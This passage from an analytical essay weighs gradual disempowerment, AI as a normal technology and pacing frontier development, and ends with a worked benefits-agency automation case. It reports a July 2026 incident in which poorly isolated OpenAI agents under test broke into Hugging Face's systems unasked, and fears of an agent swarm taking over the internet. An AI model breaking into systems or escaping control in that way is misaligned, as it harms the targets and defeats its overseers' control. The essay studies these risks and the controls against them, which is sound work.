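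Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why institutions might drift away from human interests even if every AI did what its owner asked. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they cannot work without them. AI could weaken that need in three areas:

- *The economy.* Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Businesses make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work, wages no longer carry that influence.
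- *Culture.* Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can create and pass on ideas without human hosts.
- *The state.* Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, and a government that ruins its taxpayers ruins itself. AI could supply the revenue, the surveillance and the administration.

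Kulveit and colleagues make an important addition to Kaczynski's account of people coming to depend on machines by describing institutions that stop depending on people. For example, a benefits agency may need its program, and claimants may need the agency, but the agency no longer needs many people.

The loss of influence could also be hard to see, because people might be getting richer. If wages doubled while the economy grew tenfold, labour's share would fall from 60 per cent to 12. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

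They also doubt that one institution would rescue people from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Resistance is possible, but anyone who keeps people in important roles may lose to a competitor who does not.

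Jedlička's main objection is that this account is too deterministic and pays far more attention to feedback that makes the problem worse than to feedback that would slow it down. People who lose jobs or status may strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage the machines. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. The objection is fair about emphasis, since Americans have already stopped some data-centre projects. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and explain why it might fail, so the disagreement is about how strong it would be, and neither side has good evidence on that.

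Another objection is that some people would keep control. A commenter discussing *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong agrees that society's concern for human interests depends partly on human labour, but expects power to end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AI, rather than slipping away from everyone. If a few owners are the danger, competition law and wealth taxes are obvious remedies, but they would help less if the owners themselves had lost control.

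Critics also point out that people who had lost their wages could live on shares and other property. Ben Millidge, whose reply Kulveit and colleagues cite, notes that the English landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports his claim about power, but it is weaker evidence that property would fail to protect living standards, because aristocrats did not generally starve.

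Countries that depend on oil revenue may be the best available test of whether governments serve people they don't need economically. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments can neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need. But Norway has remained a healthy democracy since it discovered oil in 1969, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make countries less democratic. Other researchers dispute their result. Governments also court pensioners, who do little paid work, because they vote. An established democracy can therefore serve people it doesn't need economically, though even Norway's government still needs human soldiers and officials.

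### Electricity as a precedent

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they object to both utopian and dystopian writers who treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and changing how people live. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan follows AI through stages: a large language model is a new method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals using it to make simple apps are early adopters. Organisations and laws then have to adapt, which takes longest. Electric power did little for the productivity of American factories for nearly forty years because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked.

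Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when outside researchers checked it at a Michigan hospital system. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt these programs slowly, and regulators can require them to.

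Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's intelligence from its power. A clever program can act only through the systems people connect it to, so companies can limit its access, monitor it and install devices that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI in this way. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified their position without abandoning it. In a May 2025 essay, they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of capability would suddenly transform the economy. In September they published a guide explaining that a normal technology could still have large and unpredictable effects. In November they published a list of shared conclusions in the magazine *Asterisk* with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect far faster change. Both groups accepted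 that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has worked with the AI Futures Project, replied in 2025 that AI spreads faster than this history suggests. An electric motor required a new factory, but a doctor or civil servant can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The software company that He and colleagues studied handed most of its coding to AI in less than a year, although software is unusually easy to change.

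A different reply is that recursive self-improvement takes place inside AI companies and does not have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), by the blogger oliviahelens, stresses that preparing for this is urgent, and suspects that the essay it answers is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it is no better an argument than Gebru and Torres's point about eugenics.

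The most awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, though nobody had asked them to. The harm did not come through a product that customers had slowly adopted. But the agents got out because OpenAI had not isolated them well enough, an ordinary failure of control of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor tell companies to prevent. The incident therefore counts more against their expectation that there will be time to adapt than against their remedies.

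### Slower development or stronger institutions?

These disagreements about the future lead to different policies:

| View | Main recommendations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity is a distraction | Audits, appeals, a human fallback, systems with a narrow purpose | Rules may come too late if AI improves quickly |
| Institutions may stop needing people | Measure human influence, limit what AI may decide or own, coordinate between countries | Anyone who gives up the benefits of AI may lose to a competitor |
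| AI is developing too fast to control | Outside evaluators, limits on the pace of frontier development | Leaves ordinary software already in use untouched |
| AI is a normal technology | Resilience, rules for each sector, better evidence about risks | Many institutions may fail together, or too quickly to adapt |

The case for limiting the pace comes from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly controlled agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

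He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government support because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

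Amodei's own position weakens the appeal. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while it called for restraint. Amodei also admits that a leading company accelerates the whole field, although he thinks it can draw its competitors towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's best practices are themselves "woefully inadequate". Although none of this shows that slowing down is a mistake, it makes outside evaluators more important, because the public has little reason to take a company's word for its own restraint.

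Pacing would also solve only part of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Amodei wants an extra year or two mainly to make AI systems safer and better aligned with people's intentions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could drift away from people's interests even if every system worked as intended, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. The extra time would help with this drift only if governments used it to change institutions as well as models.

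Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures wherever they begin. Banks, for example, can limit how much money a program may move. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems. According to an Aalborg University course page, the Danish government can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. The case for AI as a normal technology is not an argument against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes, according to a review in the law journal Jotwell.

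### Should a benefits agency automate its decisions?

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and refuses 20,000 of them. Its 200 officials each decide 500 claims. A company offers a program that would decide every claim in seconds.

Dennett, Gebru and Torres would give the agency reason to ask what the program is for and how the company tested it. A program that applies the eligibility rules to a few facts is much easier to test than a general chatbot that reads the whole file. The agency should also make sure claimants can appeal to a person with the power to change the decision.

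Under Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, the agency would first try the program in one office, on its own claims. The sepsis program shows why the company's results would not be enough. If the claims program made fewer mistakes than the officials and treated different groups of claimants fairly, the agency could extend its use gradually.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that even a perfectly accurate program would have a drawback, because the agency would lose officials who could object to a bad policy. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt cases, warned senior officials that the scheme was raising false debts. They did not stop it, so having human staff does not guarantee justice, but a program that calculated the debts as instructed would not have warned anyone.

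Limits on frontier development would hardly affect an agency that bought a simple program, but they would matter more to one that bought a language model. AI companies now replace their models so often that a model might no longer be on sale by the end of a year-long trial. Slower releases would help, but the agency could also insist on a contract that keeps the tested version available and requires a new trial before any change.

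All of these views support regular checks that don't depend on claimants complaining. Two officials could decide 1,000 of the refused claims again each year without seeing the program's answer. If the program had wrongly refused 3 per cent, they would find about 30 errors, and chance would rarely put the estimate outside 2 to 4 per cent. They would find these errors even if a letter had discouraged claimants from complaining, as could happen in Christiano's scenario.

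However, two officials could not replace the program if it failed. The agency would need 200 again to decide all the claims. A reserve of 20 could handle the most urgent tenth and train others while the agency made provisional payments to the other claimants. The views differ most over whether such a reserve is worth the money. Someone who mainly fears inaccurate programs might cut it once the program had a good record, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, a good record is what persuades an institution that it no longer needs people.

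They could still agree on where to start. The program could approve straightforward claims and pass every possible refusal to an official, along with the facts but not a recommendation. Claimants would get most of the benefit of speed, and no one would lose an income through a decision made by a machine alone. The agency would also have to promise not to reclaim money it had paid by its own mistake, or a wrong approval could lead to another Robodebt.
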